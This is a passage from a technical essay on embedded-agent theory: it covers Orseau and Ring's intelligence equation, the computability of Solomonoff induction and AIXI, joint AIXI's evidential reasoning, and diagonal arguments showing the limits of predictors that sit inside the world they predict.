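Installing the shield now has the higher value, whereas with the same initial weight of 1/4 it had the lower value when the installation was not evidence. Both values have fallen, but the value of the heart alone has fallen further, because leaving out the shield is evidence for law A, under which half of all unshielded hearts break.

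Decision theorists disagree about whether such signs should affect a choice. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the option causes, and adding a shield does not cause law B. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to agents that are part of their environment and act repeatedly. It gives one natural extension of the causal theory and two of the evidential theory, because an evidential agent can update its beliefs on its next action or on its entire policy. Orseau and Ring's designers choose a whole program, and choose only once, so treating π_1 as evidence is closer to updating on a policy.

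A user of the equation may make this decision without noticing. If ρ assigns probabilities to whole sequences that begin with π_1, then ρ(π_2 | π_1) is the ratio ρ(π_1 π_2) / ρ(π_1), and worlds that were more likely to produce π_1 gain weight. Wyeth and Hutter describe the same effect in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, for a variant of AIXI that uses one universal distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. When this variant considers an action, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that made the action more probable. They call this a kind of evidential decision theory. To avoid the shift, a user has to treat π_1 as an input set from outside and leave the initial weights unchanged.

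Orseau and Ring's remarks support both readings. They compare how an environment generates an agent to Solomonoff's sequence prediction, in which π_1 would be data like any other part of the sequence. They also describe the programmers as genuinely choosing π_1, which suggests that it is an input.

The causal reading seems better suited to designers who use the equation. If they would do the same calculation from the same information under either law, they would install the same program, so the installation would not be evidence for either law. Law A would keep its weight of 1/4, and the heart alone would win. The frequencies in the table are a better guide to the behaviour of other designers, whose choices depend on the law.

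### The number of terms

Even with all five parts specified, an exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. There are 2^(l+1) − 1 programs of at most l bits, counting the empty one. If each later state has n bits, every further step multiplies the number of possible histories by 2^n. Evaluating every program over T further steps involves about 2^(l + 1 + nT) histories. With 8-bit programs, 8-bit states and ten steps, that is 2^89, or more than 10^26. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the agent can also grow after the first step, so n has no fixed limit.

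The number of possible laws grows faster still. A deterministic law that depends only on the current state assigns a successor to each of the 2^n states, so there are 2^(n · 2^n) such laws. That is 256 laws for two-bit states and 2^2048 for eight-bit states. Storing a single law as a table is impractical even for quite small memories. Hibbard cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, and a memory of only 50 bytes has more possible states than that.

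The missing parts of the equation are a more basic obstacle than the size of the sums. If the designers had a ρ from which a computer could draw random futures, 10,000 simulated runs would be enough to estimate an agent's chance of survival to within about one percentage point, however many states there are. They could compare a few promising programs this way and ignore the rest, but they cannot draw samples from a distribution that nobody has specified.

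### Two criticisms of the framework

Soares is interested in naturalized induction, the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that contains and computes the reasoner. In his view, Orseau and Ring's equation describes the problem that humans face when they build such an agent. But the equation requires a ρ that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so he argues that it "sheds little light" on how a reasoner inside the world should form beliefs.

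He makes a related point about Solomonoff's theory. If predictors were scored on a single environment, the best ones would have that environment built in and would have nothing to learn. Similarly, if law B has all the weight in the shield example, the best agent is the heart alone, which learns nothing. Whether the best program has to learn depends on how much uncertainty the designers put into ρ.

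The best agent can also depend on whether ρ represents the designers' beliefs or the real world. Orseau and Ring accept both a biased universal semimeasure and an accurate model. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player receives the note for answering "Yes" and loses it for answering "No". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "Yes" in the 13th round. If ρ is an accurate model of this game, the best program answers "No" in that round. If ρ expresses what a sensible person would believe after twelve rounds, the best program answers "Yes" and is shot. Legg and Hutter regard "Yes" as the more intelligent answer, even though it fails.

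The framework improves on the older theory in one respect, which another of Soares's examples, the Heating Up game, illustrates. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can easily take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Legg's measure cannot represent this game, because the result depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it does. Orseau and Ring's equation can, since ρ covers the physical effects of running a program. But to find the best program, the designers would have to find out by other means how much heat each candidate generates on that particular hardware.

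More broadly, Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. They do grant that it seems to capture all the problems of being part of the environment.

For any program of at most l bits, one can define a ρ under which that program leads to high utility and every other program leads to low utility. So unless ρ is restricted, any such program could be the best one. Orseau and Ring's suggestion that the best agent in the Game of Life may have to learn is plausible for an environment full of gliders, but it does not follow from the equation.

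Ordinary expected-utility theory also takes its probabilities as given, but it is useful because people often have them from another source, such as accident statistics or a weather forecast. Nobody has a comparable source for the future states of an arbitrary program and its surroundings, so it is fair to criticize the equation as long as ρ is missing.

### Whether a definition needs a method of calculation

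Orseau and Ring's defenders can reply that a definition does not have to be an algorithm. Legg and Hutter say this about their own measure, which nobody can compute exactly. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No one can check a sequence for every regularity, so statisticians apply many tests. But if passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests.

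The reply answers the complaint that V is uncomputable, but not the one that V is undefined. Once someone fixes a universal machine, Legg's measure gives every agent a definite score, whether or not anyone can calculate it. That is enough to prove theorems, such as that AIXI has the highest score, and to begin approximating. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent first in environments with short programs, since these contribute most to the total. In the shield example, by contrast, the shield's value is 3/4 + w/4, so without a value for w there is no number to approximate.

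The reply also doesn't fit Orseau and Ring's own purpose very well. They write that they are looking for an equation of practical intelligence whose solution one could implement on a computer, and they hope that solving theirs might lead to real agents.

Legg's measure can depend heavily on the choice of universal machine, which it leaves unspecified. Hibbard proved that for any computable environment, there is a universal machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half its value in that environment. On this machine, a one-bit program encodes the environment, giving it a weight of one half, and all other environments together add an arbitrarily small amount. The choice of machine can therefore let any single environment decide nearly the whole ranking. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if only simple machines are compared, but they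 admit that nobody has found an elegant way to pick one.

Choosing a machine settles every score in Legg's measure. It would also give Orseau and Ring's equation a class of worlds and a set of weights, but it would not specify how a world's state maps to π_t or whether π_1 counts as evidence.

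## Using the universal distribution for ρ

The most obvious candidate for ρ is the universal distribution M. A user writes the agent's successive memory contents π_1, π_2, … as one long string of bits and lets M predict how the string continues:

ρ(π_t | π_(1:t−1)) = M(π_(1:t)) / M(π_(1:t−1))

Orseau and Ring suggested something close to this, a universal semimeasure biased with human knowledge. Fixing a universal machine gives every probability in their equation a definite value. It doesn't settle whether anyone can calculate these values, or whether M predicts well when the agent's own behaviour is part of the string.

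### Dividing two approximations

The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). A program can approximate M(x1) and M(x) from below, but these lower bounds do little to constrain their ratio.

Suppose that the programs found so far to print x have a total weight of 0.04. Those that then print a 1 account for 0.03, and those that then print a 0 account for 0.01, so the current estimate of the ratio is 0.75. Programs that print some other string of the same length have a total weight of 0.5, and the remaining 0.46 belongs to programs that have not yet printed enough to tell. If all of these went on to print x and then a 1, the ratio would be 0.49/0.5, or 0.98. If they all printed x and then a 0, it would be 0.03/0.5, or 0.06. Some of them will eventually print enough to tell, but others run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify those. The range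 of possible ratios therefore never narrows to a single value.

A computable distribution doesn't have this problem. If P(x1) is 0.0300 and P(x) is 0.0400, each to within 0.0001, then the ratio lies between 0.745 and 0.755, and computing both probabilities more accurately narrows the range as far as one likes. This works for any finite string x with positive probability.

The difference arises because M is only a semimeasure, and its probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount. If they added up to exactly 1, lower bounds would be enough to compute them, because once the bounds added up to 0.999, none could rise by more than another 0.001.

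No method can approach the ratio itself from below. Leike and Hutter (2017) give a short proof of this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, which they credit to Sterkenburg. If such a method existed, we could use it to build a sequence. At each step, we would search through possible continuations of the current string until the method confirmed that, after one of them, M gives a 0 a probability of at least one half. We would then add that continuation, followed by a 1, and repeat. The search always succeeds, since M gives another 0 a high probability after a long enough run of 0s. The procedure is a program, so M's probability for the correct next bit has to approach 1 along the sequence. But the procedure adds infinitely many 1s to which M gave a probability of at most one half, which is a contradiction.

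### Conditioning on continuous data

Even when a distribution is computable, its conditional probabilities can be uncomputable if the data are continuous. The probability of observing one exact real number is usually zero, so the ratio that defines conditional probability becomes 0/0 and a subtler definition is needed. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (*On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, 2010) construct a distribution that a computer can sample to any accuracy but whose conditional probabilities it cannot compute.

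We choose a whole number n at random, with probability 4/5 · 5^(−n), and run the nth program in a fixed list of all programs. As it runs, we write a number X between 0 and 1 in binary, one digit for each step. Every digit is a fair coin flip, except that if the program halts, the digit for that step is 0 with probability 2/3.

Suppose someone sees X and wants the probability of each n. A program that never halts gives X the same density as fair coin flips. For a program that halts, the density is 4/3 of that if the digit at the halting step is 0, and 2/3 of it if the digit is 1. If program m is known to run forever, the probability of n divided by the probability of m is 5^(m−n) when program n also runs forever, and a third higher or lower when it halts. Anyone who could compute these conditional probabilities could decide which programs halt, which no computer can do.

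The calculation is possible with only the first hundred digits of X, because it depends only on what each program does in its first hundred steps. Ackerman and colleagues also show that conditioning becomes computable again if the measurement includes independent noise with a computable, bounded and sufficiently smooth density. Real sensors have noise, and the memory contents π_t are finite strings, so the general uncomputability of conditioning is not a direct obstacle to finding ρ. M's conditional probabilities are instead uncomputable because M itself is. If we replaced M with a computable distribution over finite strings, the conditional probabilities would be computable too, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. Codes can rely on this difficulty, since it may be easy to scramble a random string and very hard to infer the original from the result.

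### How uncomputable prediction and planning are

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable problems by how powerful an oracle a computer would need to solve them. The first is a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program halts. A computer with this oracle can compute exactly the limit-computable functions. The next level requires an oracle that determines whether programs with access to a halting oracle halt, and so on.

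Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable. Above that level, no ordinary program's guesses converge to the right answer, so the ideal can't guide practical work. Their results, in words, are these:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a string | Can be approached from below, but not computed |
| M's probability for the next bit | Limit-computable, but cannot be approached from one side only |
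| AIXI's exact choice of action | At most one level above limit-computable |
| A choice within a margin ε of AIXI's best value | Limit-computable |
| The exact best action in a known, computable environment | Limit-computable |
| A choice within ε of the best in such an environment | Computable |

Ties between actions explain why exact choices are harder than approximate ones. Suppose two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5, and the estimates for the first are 0.51, 0.499, 0.5001 and so on, while those for the second stay at 0.5. The action with the higher estimate keeps changing, and the agent can never tell from the estimates that the two values are equal. An agent that switches only when the other action leads by some fixed margin will eventually stop switching. Its final choice may be slightly worse than the best, but the margin ε allows for this.

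In the last two rows of the table, the environment is known and its probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can calculate the values to any accuracy by ignoring rewards far enough in the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, all rewards more than 90 steps ahead together have less than 1% of the total weight. Looking ahead is therefore not the reason AIXI can't be computed even to within ε.

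AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine, and on some machines even the approximate version is at least as hard as the halting problem. Leike and Hutter also write that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, but their tables support this less directly. The lower bound that would rule out limit-computability applies to an older definition of AIXI's value, and to the best agent for one specially constructed environment. For AIXI with the newer definition, they prove only that computing its exact choices is at least as hard as the halting problem on some machines.

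The older definition counts only histories that continue to the end of the planning period. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, illustrate the flaw in this definition using an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. The other gives a tiny reward, and the environment then continues forever with no further rewards. An agent using the older definition takes the tiny reward because it ignores rewards from histories that end. With an infinite future, even the approximate version of this agent may not be limit computable.

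Orseau and Ring's equation adds up utility one step at a time, as the newer definition does, so it counts whatever the agent gains before a history stops. This means Leike and Hutter's argument also applies to it. If u and the discount weights are computable, V(π_1) is a sum divided by M(π_1), and a program can approach both from below. V(π_1) is therefore limit-computable, and so is the choice of an initial program whose value is within ε of the best. Designers could run such a calculation over the programs of at most l bits and see which one it currently selects. But they could not tell whether it would later select a different one, which is a serious drawback when they can install a program only once.

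### An agent that predicts its own actions

M's guarantee of learning requires the whole string to come from a computable distribution. If a computable environment runs the agent, the agent's memory contents meet this condition, whatever the agent does. The condition can fail if the agent uses M to choose its actions, since choosing this way is harder to compute than any of the hypotheses in M.

Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Wyeth says he looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and could not find one. The paper's "joint AIXI" is the variant described earlier, with a single universal distribution M for the whole sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … of actions and percepts, whereas the hypotheses in ordinary AIXI's mixture predict only the percepts. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it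 to the history and uses M's probability for each possible next percept. Otherwise it plans ahead as AIXI does.

In joint AIXI, the weight of a hypothesis ν after the history h and the action a is

w(ν | ha) = w(ν) · ν(ha) / M(ha)

Since ν(ha) includes the probability ν assigns to the actions, each action changes the weights before any percept arrives. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, each with weight ½, and under both, pressing a button doesn't affect the agent's chance of reward. Under the "generous" hypothesis, the agent presses the button with probability 0.9 and receives a reward with probability 0.8. Under the "mean" hypothesis, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2.

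If the agent considers pressing, the generous hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, and the probability of a reward is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. If it considers not pressing, the weights are reversed and the probability is 0.26. Joint AIXI therefore presses the button, although pressing has no effect under either hypothesis. Ordinary AIXI would treat the press as an input and put the probability at 0.5 in both cases. Joint AIXI reasons evidentially only about the action it is considering now, and does not update on the actions it intends to take later.

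The shift occurs because the hypotheses tie each pressing habit to a particular reward rate. If there were four equally weighted hypotheses, one for each combination of pressing habit and reward rate, a press would be evidence about the agent's habits but not about the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that when the weights of policies and environments are independent, the joint mixture and ordinary AIXI's mixture give the same predictions of percepts, up to a constant factor.

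They also mention a mixture that contains hypotheses about both actions and percepts but weights them only by how well they predicted the percepts. In the button example, pressing the button would leave these weights unchanged. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either ordinary AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's does. But it may be harder to compute because it is built from conditional probabilities, which a program cannot always approximate from below.

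### An environment that copies the last action

Wyeth and Hutter consider joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's distribution never reliably learns this rule. The probability it gives to the correct rewards so far, given the actions, falls toward zero. But in ordinary AIXI's mixture, that probability never falls below the initial weight of this environment.

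The proof relies on a result about M by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011). *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* considers sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits are arbitrary. The pattern is easy for a person to spot, but whether M would learn to predict the repeated bits had been an open question for six years. The same question arises in practice for a program that learns to label pictures of letters. The correct label may follow from the picture by a simple rule even if no computable distribution describes which pictures turn up.

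Lattimore and colleagues found that M can fail, using a construction that relies on the missing probability. The construction fixes a number n and starts with an empty string z. It runs the approximation of M from below until the probability of z followed by some bit exceeds 2^(−n), then adds the opposite bit to z and repeats. Each addition excludes programs with a total weight of more than 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n additions. When they stop, z0 and z1 each have a probability of at most 2^(−n).

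But z is much more probable. A short program that contains n can carry out the same procedure, print z, and then run forever without printing another bit. Describing n takes about 2·log₂ n bits, which is about 10 bits for n = 30. Ignoring constant factors, z therefore has a probability of around 2^(−10), while z0 and z1 together have at most 2^(−29). So after z, M gives nearly all the probability to the string ending there.

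Joining such strings together, with n increasing fast enough, gives an infinite sequence to which M repeatedly gives a high probability of ending. If every bit of this sequence is written twice, some of the programs that would have stopped after a bit now stop after its first copy. M therefore keeps giving a substantial probability that there is no second copy, so its probability for the correct bit does not converge to 1.

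This failure is milder than it may sound. Lattimore and colleagues note that M's probability for the correct copy stays above a fixed positive number, and that one can still use M to guess the copies. M assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending, and the probability it gives the wrong bit goes to zero. A forecaster who always names the more probable bit will therefore get every copy right from some point on.

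For an agent that calculates values, however, the missing probability can matter. Suppose action 1 gives an immediate reward of 1 and action 0 gives none. Suppose also that M assigns a probability of 0.4 to the history continuing after action 1 and 0.99 after action 0, and that a continuing history is worth another 10 units of reward. Action 1 then has a value of 0.4 · (1 + 10) = 4.4, and action 0 has a value of 0.99 · 10 = 9.9. The agent would choose action 0 and give up the immediate reward to avoid the history ending, even though it never actually ends.

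### Normalization

Solomonoff proposed a remedy for the missing probability, which is to divide it between the possible next bits in proportion to the probabilities they already have:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

If M gives ½ to a 1 and ¼ to a 0, the normalized version, M_norm, gives them ⅔ and ⅓. Most researchers had treated normalization as optional because their results held with or without it. Lattimore and colleagues show that it matters when only some bits are predictable. If a program that always halts can identify the bits it can predict, and always predicts them correctly, then the probability M_norm gives to the correct values of those bits converges to 1, even if the rest of the sequence follows no computable pattern.

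The proof concerns programs that print the correct sequence up to one of the predictable bits and then print the wrong bit. Since the rule is computable, another program can check their output and cut it off at the first violation, which gives a program that prints one particular finite string and halts. Along any infinite sequence, the weight of programs that print exactly the string so far and halt tends to zero as a fraction of M. The programs that break the rule therefore lose nearly all their influence.

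Wyeth and Hutter apply this theorem to joint AIXI. With the normalized distribution, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. Normalization does not move the conditional probabilities higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, since those of M and M_norm are both limit-computable.

M_norm rules out the possibility that the history ends, but it can still represent an agent's death as an ordinary change in the bits. In Orseau and Ring's framework, the string continues after the agent is destroyed. A memory that a fault has overwritten still has contents, and the utility function can give them a value of 0.

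The theorem does not bound how quickly M_norm learns, and Lattimore and colleagues left open whether a bound like the one for ordinary prediction holds. It also does not cover random environments, such as a lever that returns the last action with probability 0.7 and its opposite otherwise. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to these, but they did not settle the question in their 2025 paper.

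They also don't know whether joint AIXI ever harms itself in this way. Their negative theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions. In practice the agent picks them, and it may never produce a damaging sequence. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee of learning, but it does not show that joint AIXI behaves badly in the copying environment. They conjecture that there are also cases in which the joint distribution predicts better than AIXI's usual one.

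Orseau and Ring's designers are in a better position than joint AIXI because they intervene only once. Suppose they install a 1,000-bit program, π_1, in a deterministic world that takes 500 bits to describe. One hypothesis in M is a program that contains a copy of π_1, prints it, and then simulates the world from there. This program is roughly 1,500 bits long, so a forecaster using M would make at most about 1,500 errors in predicting the memory contents, even if an adversary had chosen π_1.

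### The choice of universal machine

This guarantee does little to help the designers, because it concerns forecasts made while the memory contents arrive. The designers must compare initial programs before the agent takes its first step, when the string contains only π_1. M's forecasts then depend almost entirely on its initial weights, and therefore on the choice of universal machine.

Hibbard's universal machine gives half of the weight to one chosen environment, and a similar machine can favour a law much more strongly. Suppose the new machine simulates the favoured law unless its program begins with ten 0s, in which case it runs the rest of the program on the old machine. The favoured law then has a weight of at least 1023/1024, and every program for the old machine is ten bits longer on the new one.

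The change hardly matters for long-run prediction, because it raises the maximum number of errors in any other deterministic world by only ten. But it determines which option has the higher value for the designers in the shield example. If the machine favours law A, the one with gliders, the shield has a value of nearly 1 and the heart alone a value of about ½. If it favours law B, the one with collapsing shields, the shield has a value of about ¾ and the heart alone a value of nearly 1.

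The results of Lattimore and colleagues and the theorem that AIXI is uncomputable hold for every universal machine, but Leike and Hutter prove some of their lower bounds only for specially constructed machines, built much like the one above. None of these results is a reason to prefer one machine to another.

The natural reply is to put a long record of scientific observations at the start of the string, before π_1, so that M has learned from it by the time it evaluates the agent. A law that starts with a thousandfold advantage over a rival loses it once the rival has given the record a probability a thousand times as high as the first law has. Orseau and Ring suggest biasing M with human knowledge, and this would be one way to do it.

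I think this is the best way to use M here, but it brings back the problem of identifying the agent. A hypothesis that explains the record predicts the contents of a particular block of memory only if it also specifies that the string switches from scientific observations to that block, and where in the world the block is. Two hypotheses could have the same laws of physics and predict the same record but take the later bits from different places.

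### Which missing parts M supplies

M provides three of the five things that a user of Orseau and Ring's equation has to supply: the class of possible worlds, their weights, and a procedure for the conditional probabilities. However, an ordinary computer can only approximate these probabilities, and the user doesn't know how close the approximation is.

The user can still choose whether π_1 counts as evidence, and can treat it as an input instead by replacing M with a mixture like AIXI's. V(π_1) is then slightly easier to calculate, because it no longer requires dividing by M(π_1), so a program can approximate it from below. Comparing two initial programs is still possible only in the limit, since either value may rise later.

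M does not provide the map from a world's state to π_t. As in Leuenberger's use of the equation, a program that simulates a whole world must include its own rule for extracting the agent's state. M gives a way to compare such rules by their length and by how well they fit the bits seen so far, but not a way to determine which physical bits the designers should record as π_t, or whether to keep following the original memory cells after the agent moves to another computer.

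## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Since M is uncomputable, no computable world can contain a device that outputs M's probabilities. But a predictor that people build runs inside the world it predicts, which can create two separate problems. The predictor may be too slow to simulate that world, and even with unlimited time and memory, it may be unable to predict a world that reacts to its predictions. A remedy for one problem need not help with the other.

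### Too slow to simulate its own world

Soares describes a reduced version of Solomonoff's method that a computer could run. It considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and take at most t steps between observations. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, there are about a million such programs, so one round of prediction can take about a billion steps. The world that runs the predictor must also carry out those steps, so it exceeds the limit of 1,000 and is not among the hypotheses. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of zero to its own existence. Raising t to a trillion doesn't help, because a round can then take a quintillion steps.

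The limit on length causes less trouble. A world can have short laws, and the predictor is a short search procedure plus the numbers l and t, so a program for the whole world might fit within l bits. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world could know the true physics and the initial conditions. It would lack the time to work out what follows from them, and also the memory, since a fully detailed simulation of the world includes a copy of everything the predictor is storing.

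The predictor can sometimes predict well even when its hypotheses exclude the true world. If its camera points at a lamp that switches on and off every second, a tiny program among the hypotheses produces the same observations as the full simulation. The size argument shows only that the predictor cannot consider its own world in full detail. A faster program may still give the same answers.

### A world that prints the less likely bit

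In some worlds, no program that the predictor considers gives the right answers. For example, a world might run the predictor and print a 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of ½ or less, and a 0 otherwise. We can measure the predictor's error by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. A forecaster who always answers ½ has a log loss of exactly one bit per step.

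Take a predictor that estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The first four steps are:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit printed | Probability of that bit | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 |

The total loss is 4.91 bits, worse than the 4 bits from always answering ½. The sequence keeps alternating forever, which a person would notice quickly, so one might try to improve the predictor by giving half the weight to the old rule and half to the hypothesis "1010…". But the world now runs the new predictor too. Its first probability for a 1 is ¾, so the world prints a 0, which eliminates the new hypothesis. The sequence begins 0110 instead, and the loss over four steps rises to 5.91 bits.

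Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives this argument in its general form. For any computable predictor, the world prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least one bit at every step. If the world can calculate the probabilities only to a certain accuracy, it may print the slightly more probable bit when the two are nearly tied, and the loss at that step may be very slightly below one bit.

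More computing power does not help the predictor as long as the world can still run it. No ordinary computable world can defeat a predictor with a halting oracle, but a world with the same oracle can. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The world can always run an embedded predictor, because it is already doing so. Another part of the world then only has to read the prediction and do the opposite. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the builders of an unfinished road see a map of it and continue the road so as to prove the map wrong.

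A world that contains a predictor can still be easy for it to predict. If the world instead printed the bit to which the same simple predictor assigned the higher probability, with a 1 for ties, the sequence would be 1111. The predictor would lose only 2.32 bits over the four steps, with a smaller loss at each step. The diagonal argument shows that no predictor succeeds in every world that could run it, but many predictors could still succeed in the worlds where they actually run.

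### What Putnam, Oakes and Legg proved

Hilary Putnam used the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to define how strongly any given evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) sets out two conditions that Putnam thought an adequate definition should meet. First, if the data follow any computable pattern, the probability that the next case fits the pattern must eventually rise above one half and stay there. Second, one must be able to calculate, at any point, how many more fitting cases would bring that probability above one half. Putnam proved that no probability distribution meets both conditions.

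The second condition is weaker than full computability, but it is enough to construct a counterexample. The construction is like that of the sequence that defeats any attempt to approximate M's forecasts from below. Every object is red until the calculation guarantees that the probability of red is above one half. The next object is blue, and then the process repeats.

Putnam believed that scientists' method escapes the problem. They accept the first hypothesis on their list that fits the data, and switch to the next when it fails. This method finds any true computable hypothesis that someone eventually proposes. Sterkenburg replies that a Bayesian can say the same of any hypothesis in the mixture. To get a definite method, scientists would have to specify how they come up with hypotheses. If a program can carry out that specification, the diagonal argument applies again.

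Oakes's result concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. He doubted that any prior could be calibrated for every possible sequence, but left the question open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. In his counterexample, the true chance of rain is the forecast plus ½ if the forecast is at most ½, and one minus the forecast otherwise. Whatever the prior, no forecast then matches the frequency of rain that follows it. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

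Oakes needed no assumption about computability, so his result also covers forecasters that no machine could run, but it requires the weather to depend on the forecast. Dawid replied in the same journal that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) credits both with the result that no forecasting system is calibrated on every sequence. This holds even if one checks only whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average, separately for days with forecasts above and below 50%. The proof uses the rule from the table above, with snow on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%.

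Dawid later argued that sequences on which every computable forecaster fails must be rare in some sense, because every computable Bayesian gives the whole set of them probability zero. Belot replies that they are typical by a standard topological measure of size. Neither point matters much for an embedded predictor, because if other parts of the world react to its forecasts, it can encounter one of these sequences however rare they are. Its prior will still assign that outcome probability zero.

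*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes earlier work showing that a forecaster who picks forecasts at random can be approximately calibrated on any sequence, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the random pick. Belot notes that randomizing makes no difference if the weather responds to the forecast actually issued. Calibration is also a weak standard, since a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on the sequence 101010….

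Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complex a good predictor has to be. His predictors output the next bit rather than a probability, have unlimited time and memory, and count as having learned a sequence if they eventually stop making errors. For any such predictor, another program can run it and print the opposite of each bit it predicts, and this program is longer than the predictor by only a constant. So every computable predictor errs at every step on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

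Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It stores one number, h, which counts the programs of at most n bits that print forever. It runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed as far as the next bit, then predicts that bit from one whose output matches the data. For n = 100, storing h takes about 114 bits. No general method can find h, since that would require knowing which programs print forever, so for large n the predictor exists but nobody can write it down. Legg adds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that a given program is such a predictor, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

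A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always answers 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however irregular its beginning. Legg's theorem rules out only a simple predictor that learns *all* sequences up to a high complexity. Legg notes that similar results hold for computing time or memory instead of program length, because reversing one bit takes very little of either.

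### The loss of the grain of truth

Demski and Garrabrant use "realizability" to mean the grain of truth that guarantees convergence. The world from the table cannot meet this condition. If a mixture gave this world a weight of w, it would always assign the true sequence a probability of at least w. But every new bit multiplies that probability by at most ½, so it is below 10^(−30) after 100 steps and keeps falling towards zero. Therefore w must be zero.

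Demski and Garrabrant observe that in ordinary machine learning, one can usually assume realizability without contradiction, though it may be unrealistic. When agents predict one another, the assumption itself may be inconsistent. Similarly, a predictor that is too slow for its own world could include that world among its hypotheses if it had a faster computer outside the world, but in the diagonal case the designers cannot add the missing hypothesis, because adding it changes the predictor and therefore the world, as happened with "1010…".

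The one guarantee a Bayesian mixture keeps without realizability is that its total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. The guarantee doesn't ensure good predictions in the diagonal world, because the program that predicts that world perfectly is not in the mixture.

The mixture's beliefs can also fail to settle. Suppose it contains two coins with equal weights, one that gives a 1 with probability ¾ and one with probability ¼. Each 1 triples the odds in favour of the first coin, and each 0 divides them by three. If the data start with ten 1s and then alternate between twenty 0s and twenty 1s, the odds swing forever between 59,049 to 1 for the first coin and 59,049 to 1 for the second. The predictor is most certain of each coin just before a run of evidence for the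 other. Demski and Garrabrant list further possible failures, including bad estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure. They also point out that the known results on how well AIXI *acts*, as opposed to predicts, all assume realizability.

### Scoring agents from outside

Orseau and Ring's definition seems to avoid these problems because it compares the initial programs from outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence through "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside", and that embedded agents cannot step outside the universe.

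The objection matters once someone tries to use the equation. Suppose designers can build a heart with or without a shield, and a competitor can read their calculations. The competitor sets a trap that destroys whichever design has the higher calculated value (the shielded heart if they are equal) and leaves the other unharmed. If the designers calculate 0.875 for the shielded heart and 0.75 for the unshielded one, the true values are 0 and 1. If they correct their figures to 0 and 1, the competitor targets the unshielded heart instead, and the true values become 1 and 0. No pair of numbers they write down can be correct. An evaluator outside the world could easily calculate both true values, because the competitor never sees that calculation.

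Secrecy might defeat this competitor, but another who runs the same method on the same data would get the same figures without reading anything. The size argument also applies to the designers, who cannot fully simulate the world that contains their own computers.

The designers' estimate of ρ comes from a predictor inside the world, so it has all the limits of such predictors, but none of this makes the definition inconsistent.

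### What an approximate ρ must get right

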